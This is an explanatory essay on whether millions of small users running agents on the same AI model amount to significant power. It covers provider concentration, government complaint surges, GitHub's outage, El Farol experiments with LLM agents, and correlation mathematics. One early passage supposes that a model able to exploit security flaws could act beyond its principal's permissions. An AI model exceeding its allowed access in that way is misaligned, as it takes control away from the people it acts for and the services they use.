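# Whether millions of small users running the same AI model add up to significant power

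## The question: many small budgets, one model

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying goods, filing forms or running code, rather than only answering questions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) describes agents as systems that receive instructions in ordinary language, form plans, and act in the world with little or no human oversight. Agents run on foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains once and many products and users share. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, whether a student with one agent or a bank with thousands.

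An agent's reach is the effect it can have on the world with its money, accounts and permissions. If the student's agent has a $20 prepaid card, an email account and one folder of files, it can waste the $20, send an embarrassing message and delete the folder. Aggregate reach is the combined effect of many agents that serve separate principals. The separateness matters because a company that runs ten thousand agents is still one principal with one large budget, which banks, auditors and regulators already know how to watch. It is harder to see ten thousand students with an agent each as a single unit, and perhaps they aren't one.

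### Why small budgets look safe

One natural view is that an agent can do only what its principal's money, accounts and permissions allow, so careless small users can do only small harm. Many everyday controls already work this way. Banks set card limits, websites set quotas for each account, and phones require the user's permission before an app can read their contacts. These controls don't depend on how clever the user is or, in principle, on how clever the agent is.

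The view assumes that agents stay within their permissions. Trout and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 and that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. An agent with that skill might go well beyond what its principal allowed, but this risk would exist even if only one person used the model. The worry about many people using the same model is separate and applies even if every agent stays within its permissions.

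If ten million users each let an agent spend $20 a month, an amount no bank would notice, together they spend $200 million a month, or $2.4 billion a year.

The $200 million is not a single budget, however, because nobody can direct all of it at one purpose, such as buying one company's shares. It is spread across ten million accounts under ten million sets of instructions, and one agent is buying groceries while another renews a web address. If the $20 is a subscription fee, the agents cannot spend it at all, because it goes to the developer as revenue.

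Spending can also cancel out. If all ten million agents trade the same stock, and half buy $20 worth while half sell $20 worth, $100 million of shares changes hands with no net pressure on the price. If all of them buy, the net pressure is $200 million. Timing matters too, since the agents could spend that $200 million in one hour or spread it evenly over a month, at about $280,000 an hour. Each user's budget is the same in all these cases, so the cap on each user doesn't determine which cases are harmless.

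### The argument in four premises

The case for taking the sum seriously runs as follows.

1. Small users together command large resources and permissions.
2. Their agents share a model, and so sometimes act alike.
3. Acting alike moves systems that scattered action of the same size would not move.
4. Moving a system is power only if someone can steer it, meaning that some party can choose what the combined actions bring about.

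The conclusion drawn from these premises is that a cap on each user's budget does not cap the reach of the model.

On a weak reading, that conclusion is trivially true. If each of *N* users may spend at most *b*, total spending can reach *N* × *b*, and limiting *b* does not limit *N*. The same holds for any popular product. Kettles together use a great deal of electricity, but few people think of a kettle as a powerful machine. On a stronger reading, the shared model makes the total behave differently from a total of unrelated purchases. This reading depends on the claims about acting alike and about how systems respond.

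The argument also needs the premise about steering to show that someone gains power. Without steering, many agents may still make the same error at once because they share a cause. This correlated failure may harm a market or a public office, but it gives nobody anything they can use. Steering lets someone direct many weak agents toward their own ends, as botnet operators do with networks of hijacked computers. The premise also keeps the argument from confusing what a model can do with what a person can get done with it.

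Insurers face a version of the same problem. An insurer that sells a million small policies can cap its loss on each one and still face a large total loss if one cause triggers many claims together. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, think AI agents create this kind of exposure. They report that three foundation model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at one provider could cause losses for many policyholders at the same time. They advise insurers to track exposure to frontier AI across the whole portfolio and to exclude losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider, because they consider that risk uninsurable for now. Their advice suggests that capping each policy is not enough to control the total risk, which supports the form of the argument but does not show how large the shared losses would be.

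### What small users command

Spending data give some reason to doubt that small users account for much of the money spent on AI. Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and handles invoices, can see what its American business customers pay for AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's economist, reports that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn. In October 2026, firms in the top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, more than 600 times the median firm's $16.32. Consumer spending looks similarly concentrated. BDM's *Les 100 outils IA les plus utilisés dans le monde* (2026), which draws on spending data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes the paying market in the United States as still narrow and dominated by a few heavy users.

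These figures measure what people pay for AI, not what their agents may spend for them. Someone on a free plan could in principle connect an agent to a savings account. Still, if paying users indicate where agents do serious work, a few thousand large customers may matter more than ten million small ones. In that case, existing controls on large customers would cover a good part of the risk.

Permissions may support the premise better than money does. Some things are limited to one per person, such as a legal identity, a home address, or the right to file a complaint or an application. Ten million small users have ten million of each, and a large firm does not get more of them in proportion to its budget.

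### How concentrated the models are

The next question is how many users share a model. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the providers' fractional shares. A monopoly scores 1, and *n* providers of equal size score 1/*n*. If every user has one provider, the index is also the chance that two users picked at random have the same one.

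Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applies the index to chatbot shares for September 2026. ChatGPT had 80.5%, and the next four providers had 10.9%, 5.9%, 1.8% and 1.0%. The sum is

0.805² + 0.109² + 0.059² + 0.018² + 0.010² ≈ 0.66,

and ChatGPT alone contributes 0.65 of it. Two random users would share a provider about two times in three. (The index is not the effective number, a separate measure of how many independent actors a correlated crowd amounts to.)

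Businesses spread their money more widely, though less so than a year ago. Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), a report on enterprise AI by a venture capital firm, put Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on access to language models at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. Kohli puts the index at about 0.28, treating the remaining 12% as scattered among small providers. In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), Anthropic had 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, and the same calculation gives about 0.41. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. An earlier survey by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, found that OpenAI had about 56% of enterprise spending.

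The consumer figure needs more care than the enterprise one. It comes from the web analytics company Statcounter, and Kohli treats it as a measure of chatbot usage. According to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026), the company counts only visits that reach websites through a link in a chatbot, so a person who asks for a recipe and never clicks a link is not counted. Statcounter also has to leave out Grok, which does not pass on identifying information. The figure fluctuates as well. ChatGPT's share was at a record low of 76.85% in April 2026, and Belfiore (2026), in *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre*, reports that it had recovered to 80.48% by September.

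An AI assistant's share of clicks to websites can differ greatly from its share of use. Loupia (2026), in *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA*, reports that in August ChatGPT sent 95 of every 100 visitors who reached a website from an AI assistant. Gemini sent fewer than three, although Google claims it has a billion monthly users.

Counts of visits to the chatbots themselves also differ. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT about 53% of web traffic to generative AI services, down from about 76% a year earlier, with Gemini above a quarter. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) reported 56.4% in October from the same company's data, and Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) had reported a figure under half in June. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) cites an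 estimate that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September. That estimate covers phone apps as well as websites, which may explain much of the gap.

The table compares the main measures. Where a source gives only the leading shares, the index is a minimum. The last row comes from a survey of businesses by the news site VentureBeat, described in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026).

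| Measure | Date | Largest share | Herfindahl index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks from chatbots to websites | September 2026 | ChatGPT, 80.5% | 0.66 | Kohli |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots | September 2026 | ChatGPT, over 81% | at least 0.65 | EconoTimes |
| Web traffic to generative AI services | 2026 | ChatGPT, about 53% | at least 0.34 | Similarweb |
| Enterprise spending on language models | December 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | 0.28 | Menlo Ventures |
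| Enterprise spending on language models | November 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | 0.41 | Menlo Ventures |
| Main agent platform at 162 enterprises | August 2026 | OpenAI, 33% | at least 0.17 | Marshall |

A provider's share also combines several models, because each large developer sells several at once and replaces them every few months. *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026) gives Ramp's figures for single models in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 23% of businesses' spending and 25% of the tokens they bought (tokens are the small units of text that models process). Anthropic's Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of spending and 6% of tokens, while 43.5% of the businesses were paying Anthropic. So two customers of the same provider may well be using different models.

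Kohli counters that several consumer products run on one underlying model, so brand shares can understate how many people use the same model. Which share to use depends on the type of failure. A break-in or outage at a provider could affect every version it hosts, while a quirk of judgement in one version affects only that version's users, unless related versions have inherited it.

### How many people run agents

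The market leaders for agents differ from those for chatbots. In the VentureBeat survey, 33% of the 162 enterprises named OpenAI as their main platform for building agents, 24% named Google and 11% named Anthropic. This order also differs from Menlo Ventures' spending figures, in which Anthropic is first and Google a distant third.

Most people who use AI do not seem to make serious use of agents. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports, from polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, but that covers every kind of use. In a July survey described in MediaPost's *Growth Of Sophisticated AI Use By Consumers Lags* (2026), most users knew little of what AI could do beyond basic search.

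The nearest thing to a head count is Menlo Ventures' finding that four in ten AI users have tried an agent. Applying that share to ChatGPT's monthly users, who number over a billion according to Hale, gives about 400 million people. This estimate is unreliable because people who have tried an agent may not have given it a bank card, and users in one survey may not resemble users everywhere. The gap between using AI and letting it act could be wide. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors cited by Kohli, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to assist with decisions about their portfolios, and even then the person may still have placed the trade.

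Token traffic is a poor guide to the number of principals, because one busy agent can use more tokens than many people typing questions. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models, agents now generate 80% of all tokens, and Menlo Ventures reports that their traffic has grown 37-fold since it overtook human traffic in February 2026. But in December 2025, Menlo Ventures classed only 16% of enterprise AI deployments as true agents.

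Agents that run code are the best documented group. According to Menlo Ventures, half of developers were using AI coding tools daily by the end of 2025. Spending on the leading AI developers' own coding agents has since grown from $1 billion to $24 billion. Most of these users are not the careless small users the argument describes. Kharazian finds that engineering teams made up 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, which suggests that many of the agents with the widest technical permissions run inside companies and on company accounts.

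None of these surveys counts the people whose agents can spend money, so the ten million users in the $20 calculation are an assumption. The assumption is modest, since ten million would be about 1% of ChatGPT's monthly users.

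## Sheer volume: when small users overload a shared system

The simplest way small users add up is by each asking a shared service for a little more than before. Many services stay within their capacity only because asking takes effort. Someone who thinks their council tax is too high has to find the form, learn the rules and write a letter, and most people never get that far. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), an article from the British civic technology charity mySociety, calls this rationing through friction and finds it in planning objections, letters to elected representatives and freedom of information requests.

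Language models remove much of the effort of filing an appeal. According to Computer Weekly, appealing a council tax band with an AI agent takes one click and costs about 12p.

Suppose a million people have grounds for such an appeal, 2% of them appeal each year, and the office can decide 25,000 appeals a year. The office receives 20,000 appeals a year and keeps up. If agents raise the share to 5%, it receives 50,000, and the backlog grows by 25,000 a year. After two years, a new appellant faces a two-year wait. Nobody has filed more than one appeal, so a limit of one per person would not shorten the wait.

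### A test for volume

An effect is due to volume, rather than to agents acting alike, if it would remain when every user ran a different model. In the tax example, the office would still receive 50,000 appeals, provided each model could write an acceptable letter cheaply. But if a shared model led everyone to file on the same morning, or gave every appellant the same mistaken argument, those effects would depend on the agents being alike.

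The test has to hold price and skill fixed. One popular model may be cheap because its developer spreads the cost of training over many users, and few people could afford a model if there were a million separate ones. If the test shows that volume is the problem, the service needs more capacity or fewer requests, and persuading users to switch to a wider range of models would not help.

Raw traffic counts are a poor measure of small users' activity. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, attributed 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 to bots. Thales, a French security group, says bots overtook people in 2023. No single company sees the whole web, and a bot may be a large firm's crawler rather than somebody's assistant.

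### GitHub in 2025 and 2026

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where developers store and collaborate on code, has published better figures. In April 2026, it was handling 1.4 billion commits (saved sets of code changes) and 90 million merged pull requests (accepted proposals to change a project) a month, according to the software blog basil-brightmoor (2026). By August, the monthly figures were 2.9 billion commits and about 130 million merged pull requests, GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, wrote in the company's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026).

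Commits therefore doubled in about four months, a pace that would multiply them almost ninefold in a year. Merged pull requests grew by 44%. GitHub handled about 22 commits for each merged pull request in August, up from about 16 in April, so its workload grew faster than the number of changes projects accepted.

GitHub had expected less growth. In October 2025 it began work to raise its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 its engineers had decided to design for 30 times the current scale. In a statement that Enggist reposted, the company said the main cause was "agentic development workflows", in which AI agents write, test and submit code. It said these had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025.

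The factor of 30 is a design target, and the actual load has grown much less. Gergely, who writes *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, obtained GitHub figures showing that load rose about 3.5 times over two years, with much of the rise in recent months. He doubts that this excuses the company's outages. GitHub's competitors GitLab and Bitbucket presumably saw similar growth and failed less often, and Google was already preparing for ten times as much code in mid-2025. GitHub also had 18 years of ageing systems to maintain and was in the middle of moving to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. But one pull request can touch storage, search, permissions, notifications and several databases, so a modest rise in requests can strain many parts of the system at once.

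The outage of 17 August 2026 lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes by Fedorov's account. It disrupted logins, pull requests, automated builds and Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. Fedorov said the cause was a new peak in traffic, which a critical component in one data centre failed to scale with. He ruled out a code or configuration change.

In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) traced the failure to a sidecar, a helper program that handles a service's network connections. The sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests and did not scale up. Requests backed up, the load balancers that spread traffic across servers hit their own limits, and logins began to fail across many services. Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code* explains that the rule for adding capacity tracked the main service, so the sidecar could fill up without triggering it. An existing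 setting no longer suited the load, though nobody had changed any settings that day.

A second problem then slowed the recovery. A bug in client software (the code editor VS Code, according to Techzine) made it resend failed requests repeatedly, which sharply increased traffic to an internal login service.

The initial overload passes the test for volume, because agents running on a thousand different models would have filled the same load balancers. The retries, however, came from many copies of one program reacting to the same error in the same way. That program was an editor, so giving users different models would not have stopped the retries, though different editors might have. Applying the test therefore requires identifying which shared component caused the behavior.

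GitHub has added more than three million processor cores since the spring to handle the load. To manage the retries, it is introducing limits and variable timeouts, which make programs wait for different lengths of time so that they do not all retry at once.

GitHub's published totals do not separate hobbyists' agents from those of large companies, so it is unclear how much of this load comes from small users. Company engineering teams dominate Ramp's spending data, which suggests that businesses account for a large part of it.

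### Agentic flooding of public services

Public services come closer to the case of many separate small users. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They used a language model to search for cases across 12 countries and 13 kinds of service, and found 2,288 candidates. They kept a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable source that attributed the change to AI. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials made the attribution in 58 of them.

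In 87% of the cases, a language model cheaply writes legally sophisticated text and a person does the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Most of these users therefore have something closer to a chatbot than an agent. Agents that also fill in and submit the forms could further reduce the effort.

Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. German social courts received some letters of more than 4,000 pages. These increases multiply, so if an office receives 20% more requests and each takes 50% longer to read, its total reading time grows by 80%.

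By the same test, this is mostly an effect of volume, because several developers offer free models that can write a passable complaint. A shared model might even make the complaints easier to handle, since an office can group near-identical letters and answer them together. Authorities in Germany and Japan have dismissed consultation responses in batches.

Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the surges or that they know how common flooding is. Only 25 of their 84 cases include figures for volume over time, and in some of those cases volume starts rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The researchers also searched only for positive cases, so we cannot tell from their collection what share of services have had a surge.

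They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the mistakes might not be independent. Officials in different countries read similar news about AI, and an overstretched office may find AI convenient to blame.

#### The English housing ombudsman

In press coverage of the paper, Сизов (2026) reports in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* that complaints to the housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 last year.

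The higher figure seems to count something else. The Housing Ombudsman's *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25* gives 7,082 as the number of determinations, or decisions made after an investigation, in the year to March 2025. That number depends on how fast the ombudsman works as well as on how many tenants complain. Housing Today's *Housing Ombudsman case determinations up 30% on last year* reports that the ombudsman aimed to decide 1,400 more cases that year and beat the target. Overall, enquiries and complaints to the ombudsman grew by only 9%.

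Tenants also have ordinary reasons to complain more. Findings about the condition of homes rose by 43%, and the Housing Ombudsman points to leaks, damp, mould and broken heating, along with tenants' growing awareness of their rights. AI may have helped some tenants write their complaints, but the near-tripling of decisions is weak evidence that demand nearly tripled.

#### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

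The American figures do count incoming complaints. Сизов describes a fivefold rise since 2022 at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that passes consumers' complaints on to banks, lenders and credit reporting companies. The growth rates below come from the yearly totals in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Complaints received | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
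|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

Complaints nearly tripled in the two years before ChatGPT existed, so something else was already pushing them up. Complaints doubled in each of the last two years, which fits the spread of AI better but does not prove that AI caused the increase.

Complaints about credit reports make up 88% of the 2025 total. They have grown more than 37-fold since 2019, while all other complaints together have grown roughly fourfold. AI's help with writing should be about as useful to someone with a mortgage problem as to someone with an error on a credit report, so AI alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

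In a statement on its complaint system, the CFPB lists several overlapping causes of the surge in complaints, including credit repair firms that use complaints as a business tool, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, AI tools, and new companies that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information. A firm that files for thousands of clients is one organisation with a plan, so at least part of the surge doesn't come from small users acting separately.

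### Valid claims and access to justice

When a system receives a surge of requests, most may come from people seeking what they are legally entitled to. Schmitz told TechCrunch, as Сизов reports, that this is true of the vast majority of cases in the collection. On this view, the earlier, lower number of requests reflected a failure, because complicated forms kept people from exercising their rights.

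The ombudsman upheld 71% of the complaints it decided in 2024-25, which supports this. If a tenant wins an order for repairs with a letter that ChatGPT wrote, the landlord still owed those repairs.

The CFPB's evidence is more mixed. In its annual report, the bureau blames bad actors who use language models and agents to send duplicate and spurious complaints. But companies returned only about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud, or 8% of those the bureau sent them, and one credit reporting company made more than 90% of those returns. Companies closed 37% of all complaints with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record.

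The three national credit reporting companies closed 2.1 million complaints with a correction or similar relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. That is an increase of about 60% in a year when total complaints doubled. Dividing the extra relief by the extra complaints suggests that roughly one in four additional complaints led to relief, a lower rate than before but still some 800,000 complaints. The comparison is rough, partly because companies had applied different definitions of relief.

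In National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints*, Chi Chi Wu, a consumer advocate at the National Consumer Law Center, says the complaint totals reflect massive problems with mistakes in people's credit reports.

Even valid claims take staff time, and not every surge brings more successful claims. In the German social courts, Schmitz and colleagues found that people challenged refusals more often, but found no evidence that their chances of winning had improved. In Brazil, some applicants sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. A few cases elsewhere were organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voters' registrations, which resemble deliberate flooding by hijacked devices more than a crowd of separate claimants.

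The quickest way to reduce the load is to make submitting harder again. Australia's government considered charging again for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a consultation by internet address. Governments made submitting harder in some way in 14 of the 84 cases. The CFPB now requires people who open an online account to verify a mobile phone number, and tells them to dispute errors with the credit reporting company before they complain. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) objects that the new notices make people agree to burdensome and legally dubious statements before they can get help.

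Fees and extra steps most deter poor people and those who struggle with computers. Schmitz and colleagues prefer redesigned forms and digital identity checks, which would let an office limit how many requests each person makes. Such a limit would not reduce the load from a hundred people who file one valid complaint each, which an office can handle only by adding capacity.

Public offices have a harder time adding capacity than GitHub did. British public bodies say they are getting more complaints, and longer ones, with no extra budget to handle them, according to TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* in November 2026. Even so, Schmitz and colleagues judge the effects so far to be moderate and think governments can stop most floods. They worry more that governments will do so by making services harder to use.

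### When agents compete for one limited resource

Some agents will have to account for how many others are using a system at the same time, which a person filing a complaint does not usually do. If ten electric cars share four chargers, each car's agent does best by arriving when the others stay away, so it has to predict what they will do. Agents that reason in the same way may all arrive together, so the problem is partly one of volume and partly one of agents acting alike.

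Researchers study this with the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994. Everyone wants to go to the bar, but only if it isn't crowded. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave the problem to groups of three or four AI agents in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds.

In each round, an agent either requested one unit of a resource or held back. It scored +1 if it requested and total requests stayed within capacity, or if it held back and they went over. Otherwise it scored −1. The agents knew the group's size and the capacity and saw the totals from recent rounds, but they could not communicate. Each agent had a short personality prompt, which could make it cautious, optimistic or contrarian, or add nothing. The large models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

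For comparison, Mori and Johnson calculated how often agents choosing independently at random would exceed capacity if their average total demand equaled it. With four agents and a capacity of two, each agent flips a fair coin to decide whether to make a request. Three or four of them make one in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, or 31.25%.

The table shows their results, and its last column adds a further calculation. It gives the request rate at which independent agents, all with the same rate, would exceed capacity as often.

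| Group | Agents | Capacity | Rounds over capacity | Matching independent request rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (calculated) | 4 | 2 | 31.25% | 50% |
| Small models | 4 | 2 | 53.8% | 64% |
| Large models | 4 | 2 | 72.5% | 74% |
| Random choice (calculated) | 3 | 1 | 25.9% | 33% |
| All cautious | 3 | 1 | 25% | 33% |
| All contrarian | 3 | 1 | 70% | 64% |
| All trend-following | 3 | 1 | 81% | 72% |
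| All optimistic | 3 | 1 | 89% | 79% |

Mori and Johnson suspect that the agents did badly because they reasoned alike and so made their requests at the same time, which makes total demand vary more than independent choices would. The last column suggests a simpler possibility, that the agents made requests too often. The optimists made requests in about 90% of rounds. Three agents choosing independently at that rate would exceed a capacity of one about 97% of the time, which is more often than the optimists did.

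The paper's measure of diversity supports the same conclusion. It runs from 1, for agents that act in unison, to 3, for agents whose choices are uncorrelated, and the groups with a single personality all scored about 2.9. The authors caution that agents can score high while nearly always making the same choice, as the optimists did. But agents that almost always make requests create a problem of volume, which would remain even if each ran a different model.

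These runs do not show whether similar agents do worse than mixed ones. The groups with one personality used models from three developers, so their agents shared instructions but not a model. Mori and Johnson also changed the group size, capacity, model size and personalities between runs, and they acknowledge that the gap between large and small models may partly reflect the other changes.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) came closer to comparing identical and mixed models. Seven agents used six very small language models from three families, the kind that might run inside a car or a medical device. Each model received the recent totals as a string of digits and predicted the next one. A separate program turned the prediction into a probability of requesting the resource, adjusted that probability for the agent's tendency to follow or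 oppose its model, and used the result to choose at random whether the agent made a request. Johnson ran this for 500 rounds with 20 random starts at each capacity from one to six.

The results depended on how scarce the resource was. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, mixed models overloaded the resource more often than the identical baseline, and learning from experience made them worse. When capacity was above about 60% of the number of agents, mixed models that learned almost never overloaded it. The change happened at about the same ratio of capacity to agents in groups of 11 and 15.

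At a capacity of one, mixed agents that learned and formed groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% for agents choosing independently at random. Johnson notes that some of these agents did very well, winning 84% of the time. But a request could win only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so most of those wins came from staying out while others overloaded the resource, not from getting it.

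Identical agents appear safer than mixed ones in the scarce case, but that result may not apply to copies of one model. Johnson's identical baseline consists of independent weighted coin flips, and copies that read the same history may act less independently. When Johnson let identical agents learn, all seven could herd together, and under scarcity they did worse than any other group. Both results for identical agents come from calculation, with no language models making the choices.

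## Why acting alike matters more than numbers

Agents that share a model may act at the same times as well as at the same rate, and the shared timing has a much larger effect on what the whole crowd does.

Suppose a million people each have an agent that trades the same asset. In a given hour, each agent either buys or sells $100 worth, with equal probability. The orders always total $100 million, but the net order (purchases minus sales) can be anything from zero to $100 million in either direction.

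If a million agents independently choose whether to buy or sell $100 each, their purchases and sales nearly cancel. The typical net order is about $100,000, or 0.1% of the total. This figure is the standard deviation, which measures how far the net order tends to fall from its average of zero. It grows with the square root of the number of agents, and the square root of a million is 1,000, so the typical net order is 1,000 times one agent's $100.

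### The variance of an average

Correlation (ρ) measures how much agents depart from their average in the same direction at the same time. It is 0 for independent agents and 1 for identical ones. Variance (σ²) is the average squared distance of an agent's action from its mean. Its square root, σ, is $100 in the example.

To find the variance of the average of *N* actions, measure each action from its mean, add them up, square the sum and divide by *N*². Squaring the sum gives *N*² products. In *N* of these, an agent's action multiplies itself, and the expected value is σ². The other *N*(*N* − 1) products each involve two different agents, and if every pair has the same correlation, their expected value is ρσ². So

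variance of the average = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks toward zero as *N* grows, because the agents' individual departures cancel. The second term does not contain *N*, so adding agents cannot reduce it. A million agents give a million squares but almost a trillion products of different agents, so even weak agreement within each pair can dominate the total.

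At ρ = 0.3, the first term is 0.007 and the second is 3,000, in squared dollars. The square root of their sum is about $54.77 per agent. The typical net order is therefore about $55 million, nearly 550 times the figure for independent agents, even though no agent has spent more than $100.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to AI traders and calls the second term a floor. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a similar floor for a fleet of agents built on one foundation model. Sharing a model sets a minimum on the fleet's expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and adding more agents doesn't lower that minimum. The paper's numerical parameters are illustrative, so the result supports the existence of a floor but doesn't show how high it is.

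### The effective number

The effective number is the number of fully independent agents whose average would vary as much as the real crowd's. The average of *n* independent agents has variance σ²/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for *n* gives

effective number = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

As *N* grows, the effective number of agents approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, it is 3.26 for a hundred agents and 3.33 for a million, so the extra 999,900 agents add money but almost no independence. A million users with $100 each produce the same typical swing as 3.3 independent traders with $30 million each, so a cap of $100 per user can be misleading.

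The table gives the results for a million agents at other correlations.

| Correlation | Typical net order | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | $141,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.0001 | $1 million | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | $10 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | $32 million | 10 |
| 0.3 | $55 million | 3.3 |
| 1 | $100 million | 1 |

Agents lose most of their independence at very low correlations. At a correlation of 0.01, two agents' trades would look unrelated, and an observer would need tens of thousands of trades to detect the link. Yet the typical net order is 100 times larger than it would be with no correlation.

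The correlation can be detected much sooner from the crowd's combined trades. Kohli shows that an observer can use them to estimate the effective number without seeing individual accounts. The method scales each agent's trades to have a variance of 1, adds them up across agents in each period, and divides *N*² by the average squared sum. With 750 periods, the estimate is typically off by about 5%, provided that the sums follow a bell curve and are independent from one period to the next.

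### What a single correlation leaves out

Two crowds can have the same correlation and behave quite differently. In one, each agent has a 55% chance of copying a shared coin flip and otherwise flips its own coin. The chance that any two agents both copy is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.3, which is also their correlation. The crowd's net order is close to $55 million every hour, either to buy or to sell.

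In a second crowd, each agent flips its own coin in seven hours out of ten, and all of them follow a single coin in the other three. The correlation is again 0.3 and the standard deviation is again $55 million, but the net order is around $100,000 in the independent hours and the full $100 million in the others. If the market could absorb $60 million an hour, the first crowd would never overwhelm it, but the second would in three hours out of ten. Correlated failure may look more like the second crowd, because a faulty update could leave agents independent on most days and affect all of them on one.

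Correlation also doesn't measure a constant bias that all the agents share. If every agent independently buys with a probability of 55%, their trades have zero correlation, but together they make about $10 million in net purchases every hour. Mori and Johnson's optimistic agents had this kind of bias. A constant bias is at least easier to anticipate than a sudden swing, and the market price can adjust to it.

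The formula also holds ρ fixed while *N* grows, which may be wrong. The first million users of a trading agent might be similar people with similar goals, and the next ten million might be less alike. If the average correlation fell in proportion to 1/*N*, the second term would vanish as fast as the first. In *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, Kirsch (2007) models this possibility for voters with a "collective bias" that makes everyone in a country more likely to vote the same way on a given proposal. If the bias stays equally strong as the population grows, the expected winning margin grows in proportion to *N*. If it weakens fast enough, the margin grows only with √*N*, as it does for independent voters. Intermediate rates are also possible.

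Whether ρ stays constant as users join is therefore an empirical question. There is some reason to expect it will, because each new user gets the same model as everyone else, though with different instructions and files.

### Several providers

So far every pair of agents has had the same correlation, but in practice only some users share a provider. Kohli extends the result to this case for AI agents that manage people's investments. In his first proposition, an agent's view of an asset has three independent parts: one common to all models, one specific to the provider's model, and one specific to the client.

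The proposition uses three inputs:

- *H* is the Herfindahl index, the chance that two random users share a provider.
- ρₓ is the fraction of the variance in the models' views that all providers have in common.
- *h* is the fraction of the variance in an agent's view that comes from the client's own circumstances. Kohli calls it the personalisation share.

Two agents with the same provider have everything in common except the personal part, so their correlation is 1 − *h*. With different providers it is (1 − *h*)ρₓ. The average over all pairs is

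ρ = (1 − *h*)[ρₓ + (1 − ρₓ)*H*],

and for a large population, the effective number is 1/ρ.

Kohli sets *H* to 0.66 for consumers, ρₓ to 0.48 and *h* to 0.4. Agents then have a correlation of 0.6 if they share a provider and 0.288 if they don't. Two users share a provider 66% of the time, so the average correlation is 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.288 ≈ 0.494. The effective number is 1/0.494, or about 2.0. If users were spread evenly over very many providers, *H* would approach zero, the average correlation would approach 0.288, and the effective number would be about 3.5.

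In the trading example, the typical net order would be about $70 million at consumer concentration and $54 million with perfectly diverse providers. Breaking up the market completely would reduce the swing by less than a quarter, because the models' outputs would still have much in common. This weakens the case for limiting dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur, the policy Nagaraj and Lee draw from their floor. That policy would reduce *H* and help most against a fault in one provider's model, but it would do little about errors that every provider's model makes.

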